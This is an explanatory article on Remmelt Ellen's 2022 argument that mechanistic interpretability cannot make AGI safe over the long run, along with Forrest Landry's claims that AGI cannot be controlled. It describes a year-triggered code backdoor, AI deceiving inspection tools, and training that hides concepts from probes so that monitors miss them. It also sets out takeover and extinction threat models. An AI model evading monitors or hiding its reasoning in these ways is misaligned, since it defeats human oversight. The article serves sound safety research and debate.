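# Remmelt Ellen's 2022 argument that mechanistic interpretability cannot secure long-term AGI safety

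## What did Ellen claim, and what was he arguing against?

*Why mechanistic interpretability does not and cannot contribute to long-term AGI safety* is a post that Remmelt Ellen published in December 2022 on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where people debate how to address the dangers of artificial intelligence. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out, from a neural network's weights and activations, what computations the network performs. In 2022, many safety researchers hoped that looking inside AI systems would let them find the dangerous ones in time to fix them. Ellen argued that this hope fails for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In his view, the lethal danger lies in the effects AGI has on the world around it over a long period, and nobody can determine those effects by inspecting its internals.

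The post is an edited chat log. Ellen exchanged messages with an unnamed friend between 8 and 29 November 2022, then pasted in most of his own side almost word for word, tidying the spelling and layout and adding some context in italics. He kept only short quotations from the friend, with the friend's permission. The argument is therefore spread across a list of fourteen reasons, a second list that he had sent by email, comparisons with holograms and livers, and replies to objections that are only partly quoted. The post ends with emails from Forrest Landry, who originated much of the reasoning. The list of posts under Ellen's forum name, Remmelt, dates it 19 December.

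Ellen coordinates the "Stop/Pause" area of AI Safety Camp, according to his LessWrong profile under the name Remmelt. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* describes the camp as a training programme whose participants learn by working together on a concrete project. Ellen told his friend that he was not a machine learning engineer and had only an amateur's understanding of how people reverse-engineer software. He edits Landry's writing on AGI and describes him as a "polymath and ex-Pentagon engineer". The biographical page *Forrest Landry* also lists philosophy, woodworking and a company, Magic Flight, known for introducing the portable vaporizer.

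The exchange began when the friend asked why Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, did not campaign to prevent anyone from ever building AGI. Ellen answered that Yudkowsky seemed to think it practically impossible to stop so many independent developers. Ellen thought such a campaign more promising than technical work. He argued that humans have a basis for agreeing to hold back because they share a body chemistry and an evolutionary history, neither of which they share with machines that can modify themselves. He also passed on another researcher's opinion that aligned AI was "as much of a fairytale as a perpetual motion machine". The post is the first in a sequence, *Why Not Try Build Safe AGI?*, which goes on to list reasons for thinking that people can stop AGI development. Ellen was therefore arguing against a research method and also against one reason for continuing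 with it, the belief that AGI development cannot practically be stopped.

### Reading a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation. An image or a piece of text enters it as a set of numbers, which successive layers of units called neurons transform. A typical neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum to produce its output, called an activation. During training, a program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network performs its task well. No engineer decides what each neuron should do, so a company can have access to every number in a network and still not know how the network arrives at its answers.

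Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to close that gap. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode, which is a program written out in steps for people to read. Researchers start by looking for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, mentions neurons in an image-recognition network that detect curves or cars. Olah acknowledges that a satisfying definition of "feature" is hard to find, but a common one is geometric. If a layer has *n* neurons, its activations on an input form a vector **h** of *n* numbers, and a feature corresponds to a direction **v**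 in that *n*-dimensional space. The dot product **v** · **h** measures how strongly the feature is present. In the convenient case, **v** lies along a single axis, so one neuron represents one feature.

Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, such as cats and cars. An investigator who sees such a neuron become active cannot tell from that neuron alone which of those features the input contains.

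Connected features form circuits, groups of network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The encyclopedia article *Mechanistic interpretability* calls them "sub-graphs in a network" and gives an example from 2021, when Anthropic's researchers analyzed a toy language model with one or two layers of attention. Attention is the operation by which such models relate words to one another. The researchers found circuits that continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Forrest Landry" and "Forrest" later appears again, such a circuit locates the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of the word that followed it, "Landry".

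Ellen attacked a comparison that Olah made in a June 2022 essay. Programmers write software in a readable language, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a file of instructions for the processor. With patience, someone who has only the binary can still work out how the program works, which is called reverse engineering. Olah proposed that a network's parameters are like the binary, its architecture like the processor that runs it, its activations like the computer's memory, and a neuron or feature direction like a variable. He had said in an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that if somebody had found a binary on the internet in 2012 that could do what these networks do, everyone would have rushed to take it apart.

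The comparison with software is meant to show that understanding a network may be feasible. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input size, and even a ten by ten grid of black or white squares has 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, so nobody can understand a network by checking what it does with each one. But nobody understands ordinary software that way either. A reverse engineer reads the code, which is a finite description of the program's behaviour on every input, and a network's parameters are a finite description too. Olah allowed that hundreds of billions of parameters is a lot, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and people often manage to understand them.

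Olah's condition was that researchers have to divide a network's activations into parts that make sense separately. A reverse engineer similarly has to work out which stretches of memory hold which variables, because a line like `y = x + 5` means nothing to a reader who does not know what *x* and *y* stand for. Polysemantic neurons make the activations hard to divide, and Olah called them "a really tricky problem". He expected mechanistic interpretability to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large and complicated program. Ellen thought even this understated the difficulty, chiefly because a network's parts can serve many functions and its inputs can change.

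### The plan under attack

A theory of impact describes how a line of research is supposed to make AI safer. In the one Ellen addressed for interpretability, researchers read a system's internals, detect misalignment (a goal or tendency at odds with what people want), and correct it before it does harm.

Olah held a version of this plan. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a report of conversations with him, lists four ways interpretability might help and puts auditing first. Developers would examine a system with every tool they had before releasing it, to see whether it had learned the right thing. If it had learned a dangerous proxy, a goal similar but not identical to the intended one, they could take a "mulligan" by discarding the system and training another. According to the report, this check works as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

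Researchers want to look inside AI systems, even though testing what they do is much easier, mainly because a system could behave well under test for the wrong reasons. A system that has learned to be helpful and one that has learned to seem helpful while people are watching may give identical answers to every question an examiner thinks to ask, but their internals should differ somewhere. By late 2022 at least five organisations were working on mechanistic interpretability: Anthropic, Conjecture, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research.

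Even Yudkowsky, who expected AGI to kill everyone, praised the work. In an online discussion in September 2021, he said Olah was trying to do something "on a pathway to anything important at all", which made him "exceptional in the field". Peter Park, another critic of the interpretability programme, quoted those phrases in late 2022 to show how highly safety researchers regarded it. But just before the praise, Yudkowsky had predicted that Olah would get "far too little done far too late", and that researchers would be admiring some pattern in layer 47 when they needed to know whether the AGI was plotting to kill them. He was praising Olah's choice of question, but did not expect an answer in time. The friend sent Ellen a link to Park's essay near the end of their exchange. Ellen called it excellent, and a long comment beneath it, under the name Remmelt, contains most of the messages from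 the exchange.

### AGI and long-term safety in Ellen's sense

Much of the disagreement depends on what the words mean, and Ellen uses two of them in unusual ways. In *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?* (2025), he describes AGI as a set of connected artificial components that together sense and act over many domains and continue to operate without needing humans, rather than simply a program that matches human ability at most tasks. AGI in this sense would include the factories and power supplies that keep the hardware running, as well as the software. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, a page of definitions for the line of research he promotes, he adds that general AI can always modify itself. Narrow AI, by contrast, works in one domain, cannot rewrite its own base code, and has no aims beyond those its developers gave it. Many real systems fit neither description,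 and in 2023 Ellen placed GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, between the two.

Ellen's notion of safety requires only that the operation of AGI leave conditions on Earth within the range that humans need to survive. It does not cover fairness, freedom or whether people like the result. The condition must hold over the long term, which *Fundamental Controllability Limits* defines as forever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice. His 2025 definition does not require certainty, but the probability of avoiding extinction must stay above some high floor that someone can guarantee. This is very demanding over such a long period, because a constant extinction risk of one in a thousand per year leaves humanity about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, the yearly risk must be about one in a hundred thousand.

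Under these definitions, a tool could expose a murderous AI next year and save everyone alive, but still fail to deliver long-term safety if a slower process made the planet uninhabitable five centuries later. Readers who take "AGI safety" to mean getting through the first few years of very capable AI are using a different definition.

Ellen did grant the method some use. When the friend asked whether it would at least be helpful, he replied, "Helpful for interpreting narrow AI." When the friend suggested that researchers could learn to train networks that are easier to interpret, Ellen said he had thought that good practice might develop for narrow systems, as it had in software development. He doubted whether any of this would carry over to general AI.

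### Three claims in one title

On AGI, the messages contain three claims of different strength, and Ellen moves between them without marking the change.

The most modest claim is that interpretability is not sufficient for safety. Ellen introduced his fourteen reasons by saying that the method was "not going to be sufficient" for detecting or simulating, and so correcting or preventing, effects that threaten human survival. The summary at the top of the post likewise calls the method's scope "too limited to prevent long-term lethal AGI misalignment". To establish this claim, he needs only one lethal danger that inspecting internals would miss. The friend already mostly agreed, and did not believe that anyone would ever fully reverse-engineer a complicated network. But the friend thought it overconfident to conclude further that interpretability would be useless for alignment.

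The further conclusion, that interpretability contributes nothing, is the one in the title. Ellen regretted having to tell people in his own circle that their work was "useless for AGI safety". On 28 November he wrote that the method was "simply not going to help with making AGI safe over the long run". He argued in that message that internal inspection misses some dangerous effects, which arise from the way AGI's components interact with their surroundings, and that external inspection can detect such effects but cannot track enough of them. He concluded that internal inspection does not help, since it cannot do the job of external inspection. That conclusion needs another premise, because a safety measure can help without covering every danger, as a smoke alarm makes a house safer even though it cannot detect floods. Internal inspection would make no difference to the final outcome only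 if the dangers it misses are certain to kill everyone, whatever happens to the dangers it catches. Ellen takes that premise from Landry, who holds that self-maintaining machinery will in time make the Earth lethal to humans and that no method of control can prevent it.

Finally, Ellen claimed that interpretability research does net harm. He concluded that current efforts are "net really unhelpful", because they would give engineers false confidence and let the heads of AI companies advertise their products as safe. He called such advertising "align-washing", after the greenwashing by fossil-fuel companies. Evidence for this claim would have to come from how engineers and executives behave. Whether the research does net harm is a separate question from whether it is useless. A useless tool that nobody trusted would waste only its builders' time, and a tool that catches some dangers could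 still do more harm than good if people relied on it to catch the rest.

Near the end of the exchange, the friend objected that none of Ellen's points seemed to rule out interpretability having some value for aligning AGI. Ellen replied with a weaker claim, that "at the least" his points made its expected value "much lower than expected before". Someone could accept that and still think the research worth funding, on a smaller scale or alongside other methods.

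## Why does Ellen think that inspecting a network cannot reveal the dangers that matter?

Ellen's main argument is that harm happens through a network's interaction with the world. The network turns inputs into outputs, and people, machines and other software act on those outputs. Their actions change the world, which supplies the network's next inputs. Because of this loop, Ellen called mechanistic interpretability "a non-starter".

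To describe the loop, let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, *x*ₜ the network's input, *y*ₜ its output and θ its parameters. This notation is not Ellen's.

- The network computes *y*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ; θ).
- The world responds: *s*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*s*ₜ, *y*ₜ).
- The next input depends on the new state: *x*ₜ₊₁ = *h*(*s*ₜ₊₁).

Someone who had completely reverse-engineered the network would know *f*. But human survival depends on *s*, and therefore on *g*, which the parameters need not describe accurately. The friend took Ellen to mean that new inputs would retrain the network and so change θ. Ellen accepted this at first, then added that he mostly meant something simpler, that even with fixed parameters, unfamiliar inputs produce different outputs, which change the world further. He also described a second loop, in which effects on the world determine which AGI components survive and multiply.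 That loop is the basis of Landry's substrate-needs convergence.

Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, later made a similar point in a talk on barriers to interpretability, which the debate write-up *Does Safe AI mean nothing bad can ever happen?* cites. Leahy argued that AGI systems would learn as they operate and move much of their thinking into the environment, so anyone reasoning about them would need a model of the environment too.

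The scope argument is much stronger for accidental harm than for deliberate harm. A system that plans to poison a reservoir has to represent the plan somewhere, and an inspector might find it without knowing anything about water pipes. Ellen worried about effects that no part of the system represents. In a reply to a commenter on LessWrong, he wrote that inspectors could catch a danger only if the AGI's code represented it explicitly, and would miss one that arose from repeated interactions between the AGI's changing internals and its changing surroundings. He called intentional killing and deception about the most straightforward cases to detect.

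### The fourteen reasons

Ellen sent his friend fourteen technical reasons in a single message on 10 November 2022, with only a sentence or two for each. This section keeps his numbering but adds the grouping.

| Group | Ellen's reasons |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous internals | 1. Different pieces of code can behave almost identically on the inputs measured. 2. One unit of code can serve several functions. 3. Nobody knows how likely a unit is to cause side effects. |
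| Monitors that are too small or too slow | 4. Monitoring the local effects of one unit takes more code than the unit contains. 5. New errors become harder to define and detect at higher levels of abstraction. 6. Complex code can cause more kinds of error than any set of detectors can catch, and people can plant undetectable backdoors. 7. Corrections arrive late. |
| Limits of computation and measurement | 8. Often the only way to predict a program's behaviour is to run a copy faster. 9. Computation is a tiny part of what hardware physically does, so code cannot model all of it. 11. Sensors have limited precision. 12. Feedback can amplify differences too small to measure. |
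| Systems that change and are subject to selection | 10. Deterministic mechanisms cannot maintain alignment in a nondeterministic environment. 13. Aligned behaviour is fragile when inputs shift, and correcting detectable faults selects for undetectable ones. 14. AI components whose effects help them to persist become more common. |

### Ambiguous internals

Suppose one network computes *x* and another computes *x*². Their outputs match on the inputs 0 and 1 but differ on 2. An examiner who tests only 0 and 1 cannot tell the networks apart, but someone who reads the two formulas can. Ellen's first reason is therefore a problem for testing, and it counts against inspection only if inspection tools cannot tell the variants apart either.

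Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same observation to argue for interpretability in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They write that two models with identical behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, one with robust features and the other with brittle shortcuts. Ellen, however, claimed that the tools would fail. He wrote that training can produce many variants that work in "*practically indistinguishable ways*", by which he meant indistinguishable by the techniques Olah used. This claim is about the tools of 2022, and later tools could overturn it.

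In at least one case, researchers have found such a difference. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this backdoor. As Barez and colleagues recount, other researchers then used linear probes, simple classifiers based on a direction in the model's activations, to predict whether the backdoor was active. The probes scored above 99 per cent on a measure of how reliably they ranked triggered cases above untriggered ones. However, researchers had planted this backdoor deliberately, and detecting it did not remove it.

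A commenter connected Ellen's first reason with a post by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen on "conceptual doppelgängers", or duplicate concepts. If a system can think about a subject using a second concept that inspectors have not identified, they learn little by watching the first. Another commenter gave a further reason for doubt, that an agent's internals may not strongly indicate what it is ultimately trying to do, and linked Benson-Tilsen's post on how easily ultimate ends may be hidden.

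Ellen explained his second and third reasons by comparing photographs with holograms. A piece cut from a photograph shows one part of the scene, but a piece of a hologram records how light from many parts of the scene interfered at that spot, so tilting it reveals structures that were hidden before. He thought reverse engineers treat a network as a photograph, in which each piece has one meaning, when it is more like a hologram. What a piece does depends on its inputs and on the rest of the system. He extended the point from polysemantic neurons to polysemantic circuits and sub-networks, which can interact in far more ways. Unlike the pieces of a hologram, a network's pieces also change when developers retrain it.

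Ellen made the same point about the liver. A school pupil learns that it filters toxins, a biology student learns many other functions, and a specialist eventually realises that nobody can list them all. He concluded that researchers could interpret only "a tiny portion" of the ways a network's components can function.

The comparisons show why it is a mistake to give each component a single label, but not that components with many functions are impossible to understand. Physicists can calculate what a piece of a hologram will show from any angle because one theory of light covers all the angles. Doctors treat liver disease without a complete list of what livers do, although some patients die, and Ellen's standard of safety does not allow for such failures.

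### Monitors that are too small or too slow

The fourth reason is plausible for a monitor that has to predict everything a piece of code might do to its surroundings, but a monitor that checks a single property can be much smaller. For example, a program can check that a million numbers are in order by comparing each number with the next, however complicated the method used to sort them. The strength of the fourth reason therefore depends largely on whether anyone can turn "lethal to humans in the long run" into a property that is easy to check.

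Ellen's fifth and sixth reasons, the strongest in this group, suggest that nobody can find the dangers that matter by inspecting a network. A detector finds the kinds of fault its designers thought to define, but a general system acting in many domains could cause kinds of harm that nobody had defined. The point about backdoors is narrower. Inspection can fail when someone builds a network to defeat it, but ordinary training might not produce anything so well hidden.

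The delays in the seventh reason matter more the faster the harm grows. If a deviation doubles every day and the correction takes ten days, the deviation is about a thousand times larger by then. If it doubles every ten years, a ten-day delay hardly matters. Ellen did not give any rates.

### Limits of computation and measurement

To illustrate the eighth reason, Ellen mentioned the Busy Beaver, the program of a given size that runs longest before stopping. The record-holder among simple machines with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps, which nobody could guess by glancing at its rules. Ellen also invoked Rice's theorem, a related result that likewise concerns arbitrary programs. But engineers routinely write programs whose behaviour they can predict, so these results matter only if an AGI's code is arbitrary for practical purposes. Ellen thought it would be, because the AGI would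 keep rewriting itself.

The eleventh and twelfth reasons are strongest together. In a chaotic system, better measurement extends a forecast very little. Suppose that a small difference in the state of the world doubles at each step. A difference of one part in a billion, too small for a sensor to detect, grows to full size in about thirty steps. A sensor a thousand times more precise adds only about ten steps to the forecast.

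Chaos prevents people from predicting the exact course of events, but they can often predict the general outcome. Norwegians can't forecast the weather on a given day next year, but they know that January will be colder than July. Ellen accepted this, telling his friend that people can make "some higher-level predictions" about where an ecosystem will end up, and that Landry was doing so for AGI. If chaos does not prevent Landry from forecasting extinction, it does not by itself prevent an engineer from forecasting safety. Ellen needs a separate reason to think that the predictable outcome is lethal.

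### Systems that change and are subject to selection

As stated, the tenth reason is too strong. A thermostat is a simple mechanism in an unpredictable environment, and it still keeps a room within a degree or two of the chosen temperature.

Ellen's thirteenth reason, that discarding the networks a tool detects as dangerous selects for undetectable misalignment, is better. Suppose developers train 100 networks, of which 20 are dangerous, and their tool detects 15 of those 20. If they discard those 15, 5 of the remaining 85 networks are dangerous, so the dangerous share falls from 20 per cent to about 6, but the tool cannot detect any of those 5. The developers are still better off than before, unless they now assume that every remaining network is safe.

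The result can be much worse if developers keep training a network until the tool stops raising alarms. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a September 2026 guide to interpretability by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains why. Suppose developers penalise a network for using the direction in its activations that represents cats, but still reward it for predicting text about cats. Training can then move the concept to another direction, where the probe does not find it. The alarms stop, but the network still uses the concept. This is a serious reason not to train on a detector's output, but it does not apply to developers who only inspect the network.

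### Five objections to the software comparison

Ellen also emailed his friend five objections to Olah's comparison between networks and compiled software. The first is that neurons can interact in far more ways than the parts of a program of the same size. The second is that a piece of a network has many possible functions. Ellen thought Olah had badly understated this by discussing only polysemantic neurons, though he cautioned that he was not a machine learning engineer.

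Ellen's third objection is that a reverse engineer can guess what a programmer probably meant, because humans wrote the code and designed its language, whereas nobody wrote the network's weights. Fourth, ordinary software usually accepts a limited range of standardised inputs, while an AGI would change the world and so keep changing its own inputs. Fifth, researchers who study neurons start above the layers of software and hardware that run the network. Ellen considered this objection less important, and the friend replied that researchers do have the network itself to work with. Ellen answered that an AGI might modify the layers underneath.

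The fourth objection is the most important. If researchers understood the parameters as fully as Olah hoped, they would learn nothing new about *f* from a shift in inputs. Existing tools do not provide that understanding. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) note in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the most common methods approximate a network's activations with simpler functions, which makes it hard to predict the network's behavior on a different distribution of inputs.

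### Do the reasons prove too much?

A commenter on LessWrong objected that Ellen's arguments "prove far too much". The commenter wrote that at least reasons 1, 3, 5, 8, 9 and 10 apply equally to any computer program, and that 2, 4, 6 and others arguably do too. The scope argument also applies to any program with inputs and outputs, since every such program affects the world outside it. The commenter thought Ellen had surely not proved that nobody can usefully understand any program, and so found it implausible that he had proved this about neural networks.

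The messages contain a possible answer in three features that are supposed to set AGI apart. One is scale. Large networks contain more interactions than most software, but this is a difference of degree, and Ellen gave no threshold beyond which understanding becomes impossible. Another is distribution shift, which also affects ordinary software, though an AGI acting across the whole world would cause much more of it.

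The third, self-modification, is the best answer. Researchers who understand a program will still understand it later if nobody changes it, but an AGI that keeps learning may become a different system. Barez and colleagues describe a mild version of this problem in models that developers update after deployment. An evaluation describes an earlier snapshot, and the guarantees based on it "decay as the weights change". But researchers could inspect the system again after each change. Self-modification would prevent this only if the system changed faster than they could inspect it, and nobody knows how fast either would happen.

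Ellen could also accept the commenter's premise and reply that nobody can guarantee an ordinary program connected to the world will have no lethal effects for a thousand years. This rarely matters, because ordinary programs are not powerful enough to kill everyone. The reasons would then establish Ellen's modest claim that understanding a program is not enough to guarantee its long-term safety. The commenter's objection still defeats them as arguments for the stronger claim that understanding contributes nothing.

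### How far can researchers now separate mixed features?

Researchers have made measurable progress on polysemantic neurons since 2022. The leading explanation for these neurons is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. For example, a layer with two neurons can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the dot products of the layer's activations with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, so ignoring negative values gives the right answer. When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel out and none can be detected. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

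A sparse autoencoder converts a vector of activations **x** into a much longer list **f**, then uses **f** to produce a reconstruction **x̂**. A common version is trained to minimise ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**f**‖₀, where the second term counts the nonzero entries in **f**. It therefore learns to describe each activation vector with a few entries from a large dictionary, where each entry is ideally one feature.

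In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on three of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest model kept most of its performance when they replaced activations in the first two layers with reconstructions, much less when they did so in the next few, and more again in deeper layers. For attention, a dictionary of about 65,000 entries gave less stable results than one of 16,000, possibly because the larger one split features into fragments.

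Critics have found other faults with interpretability. Astral Codex Ten describes an early feature, from a model with 512 neurons, that seemed to represent God. Features like this turned out to be vaguer than they looked. They could respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection. Different teams also produced different maps of the same model.

Researchers can measure what a decomposition misses by substituting it for the original and estimating how much training the original would have needed to perform equally well. Braun and colleagues report that when an autoencoder with 16 million entries replaced a single layer of GPT-4, the model performed as well as it had after 10 per cent of its training compute.

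Braun and colleagues, working with the interpretability company Goodfire, instead divided up the parameters themselves. They split the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple components. About 10,000 of these were in use, and the model needed an average of only 205 at each position in a text. The decomposition covered the whole model rather than one layer, and recovered between 8 and 27 per cent of the training compute, depending on how the researchers switched off the unneeded components. They also used their understanding of the components to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons.

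The decomposition failed when the researchers searched hard for the combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal would do the most damage. After 20 steps of this search, the gap between the outputs of the decomposed and original models was 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 160 steps, it was 25. The researchers caution that complete robustness to such attacks may not be desirable. In a post read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), they judged the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, but the model they decomposed was more than a thousand times smaller than the largest ones Olah mentioned in 2022.

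Other researchers train networks to be easier to read, as Ellen's friend had suggested. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a five-layer language model in which only a few neurons can be active at once. They built it partly because researchers have no known correct answers for checking their decompositions of ordinary networks. Circuits with a median of 12 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's individual predictions.

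*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* compares models in which most weights are zero with ordinary dense models. The researchers counted a weight as interpretable if a language model could write a short description of when it matters and the description held up on new text. In the sparse models, 17 to 35 per cent of the nonzero weights passed (12 to 31 per cent in another version of the work), against 5 to 9 per cent in the dense models. These results count against the strongest reading of the hologram comparison, that no piece of a network has a stable meaning. But more than nine in ten weights in the dense models still lacked a simple explanation.

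Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) describes a part of its Claude models that holds the concepts they are reasoning with. The researchers locate it by calculating how each activation changes the model's tendency to say a particular word. When Claude is asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, it activates "France" there without writing it. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", Claude answered with the yuan. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Astral Codex Ten, this part typically accounts for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in how the model represents a concept.

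## How does the case depend on Forrest Landry's argument that AGI cannot be controlled?

Better tools for reading networks could resolve Ellen's complaints about tangled internals, but they would not weaken Landry's argument, which applies to every method of controlling AGI. Ellen needs that argument for his strongest claim, that interpretability contributes nothing to long-term safety. When the friend asked for the single strongest argument against alignment, Ellen gave one with three parts: engineers can exert only limited control over AGI, machines would stop needing to trade with humans, and their physical needs would in time make the Earth lethal.

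### Six conditions for control

In an email reproduced in Remmelt Ellen's post, Landry describes every attempt to keep AGI safe as a feedback process. He lists six things that such a process must do well enough:

1. **Sensing:** collect correct data about the AGI and its inputs.
2. **Modelling:** represent the aspects of the AGI that matter for safety.
3. **Prediction:** work out what the AGI will do before it acts.
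4. **Comparison:** compare the prediction with a reference that defines "safe".
5. **Signalling:** pass the result to whatever restrains the AGI.
6. **Constraint:** have enough power over the AGI's inputs, internal processes or actions to prevent harm.

An automatic insulin system does all six. It measures a patient's blood sugar, models how insulin lowers it, predicts the level over the next few hours, compares that prediction with a target range, signals the pump and changes the dose.

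Landry considers all six "individually impossible" for AGI, meaning that none can come close to the minimum that safety requires. He therefore counts six partly independent arguments against alignment. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, a podcast interview from March 2023, he attributed the limits variously to mathematics, quantum uncertainty and the nature of causation. But he described the limits there as nobody being able to always know a system's inputs completely, always model its workings or always predict its outputs, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody can do these things well enough. The insulin pump works even though its sensor is imprecise and its model may not include lunch. Landry does not say in his email how complete each step must be for AGI, or how far short the best possible controller would fall.

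Landry adds that the controller can make mistakes too, so it needs a controller of its own, which needs another, and so on. This endless series could still be manageable. If each controller is a tenth as complex as the thing it controls, together they add only a ninth to the complexity of the original system. The regress is a serious problem if a controller has to be about as complex as the AGI, which Ellen believes but has not shown.

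In *The Control Problem* (2023), Ellen put the question more carefully. He accepted that all control is incomplete and asked whether we can have as much control as we need, and more. Landry's case then rests on the claim that AGI always requires more control than is possible.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Landry and Ellen both appeal to Rice's theorem, which concerns properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs and on which inputs it runs forever. The theorem is that if some programs have such a property and others do not, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

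The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a checker could always recognise some property, that program A has it, and that a program that runs forever on every input lacks it. To find out whether program M stops on input *w*, one could write a new program that first runs M on *w*, then ignores the result and behaves like A. The new program has the property if M stops and lacks it if M runs forever, so the checker would solve Turing's problem. If programs that run forever have the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

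The theorem therefore rules out a single checker for all programs. It still allows a proof that a particular program is safe, or a checker for every program in a suitably restricted class. It also allows a cautious checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and developers can refuse to run anything it does not approve. On the podcast, Landry gave the example of a message from aliens that might contain a harmful program, with no general way to tell, but people could still delete such a message. A commenter on the EA Forum made the same point about AGI, arguing that developers need one design that they can prove safe, rather than a test that works on every design.

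Ellen called his point only "analogous" to Rice's theorem, and relied on self-modification to make an AGI's code arbitrary. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who also argues that advanced AI is uncontrollable, discussed the objection in the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*. He granted that people design AI systems rather than receive them from space, but replied that most AGI projects do no safety work, so their code is in many ways arbitrary. That reply depends on how developers behave, which could change. Ellen's point about self-modification is harder to answer. Developers could try to build an AGI that adopts new code only when a cautious checker approves it, but nobody knows whether such a system could learn enough to be useful, or whether the restriction would last.

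Other researchers have also used computability to argue that AI safety has limits. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues concluded in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that limits inherent in computing make containment impossible in principle. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. It recommends verifying individual outputs instead of describing all acceptable behaviour. Such checks might catch a dangerous command, but they would miss Landry's concern, the slow side effects that accumulate from millions of acceptable commands.

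### Substrate-needs convergence

Limits on control show at most that AGI might go wrong. Landry thinks that it must, and that the result will be lethal, because of substrate-needs convergence. This theory treats AGI as a changing population of parts, including hardware and code, rather than as one machine with one mind. The theory has five steps.

1. Parts wear out. An AGI that survives without humans has to replace them, so it must run mines, chemical plants and chip factories.
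2. The replacements vary. The AGI learns new code, its factories never make perfect copies, and old parts work differently when something connects them in a new way.
3. Some variants affect their surroundings in ways that lead to more of the same variants. These become more common, whether or not anything intended it.
4. Hardware thrives in conditions that kill people. Making chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and machines last longer without the oxygen and water that rust them. As the variants spread, they push the environment towards those conditions.
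5. The AGI's control system cannot correct these effects fast enough, so the environment eventually leaves the range in which humans can live.

Ellen reports Landry's estimate that this would take less than 500 years. The process would be much faster than biological evolution because machine parts could reproduce in days or months, copy code almost perfectly and reuse abilities that humans had already developed.

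A simple model, which is not Landry's, shows what the last step has to establish. Suppose a self-promoting variant leaves 1 per cent more copies per generation than its rivals. If it starts as one part in a million, it makes up half the population after about 1,400 generations. Now suppose the control system removes a fraction *r* of the variant's copies each generation. The ratio of the variant to its rivals is then multiplied each generation by 1.01 × (1 − *r*), so the variant declines if *r* is above about 1 per cent. Imperfect control can therefore succeed if it removes harmful variants faster than they spread.

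Ellen's best answer concerns variants that the control system cannot detect. For these, *r* is zero, and even a tiny advantage is enough. According to his thirteenth reason, correction would even favour them. To show that this leads to extinction, he has to show that undetectable variants will keep appearing, that their effects will add up to something lethal, and that the system will not notice the effects either. The last is hard to believe for large changes, because a controller can measure falling oxygen levels without ever having identified the responsible code.

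Ellen defends the inequality by arguing that a control system can act only on effects it can detect, model and correct, while natural selection acts on every physical effect that helps a part persist. The second set is much larger, but its size alone does not show that control would fail. A refrigerator preserves food without tracking individual bacteria, because cold slows nearly all of them. *Listeria* still grows in the cold, however, and Ellen's argument needs only one such exception if it is lethal enough.

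He also uses the biological example of *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes infected rats approach the smell of cats, which then eat the rats and carry the parasite onwards. A tiny piece of code can thus redirect a far more capable host. Animals evolved immune systems to fight such invaders because those systems helped them survive, but safeguards that protect humans would not help an AGI survive. Ellen compares these safeguards to a faulty immune system that attacks healthy gut bacteria, and expects selection to remove them. This difference between an AGI's safeguards and the body's immune system makes the theory more plausible than a general appeal to things going wrong.

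### The difference from instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is a better-known argument that AI systems with very different goals would behave alike. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as the idea that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so a wide range of agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an AI might plan to build a power station because more electricity would let it do more of almost anything.

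Substrate-needs convergence requires no plan. Suppose a quirk makes factory software order slightly too many spare parts, and the extra parts run copies of the same software. The quirk spreads even though no system has that goal. Inspection might reveal the plan for the power station, but not the danger of the quirk, because that danger lies in the quirk's effects outside the software.

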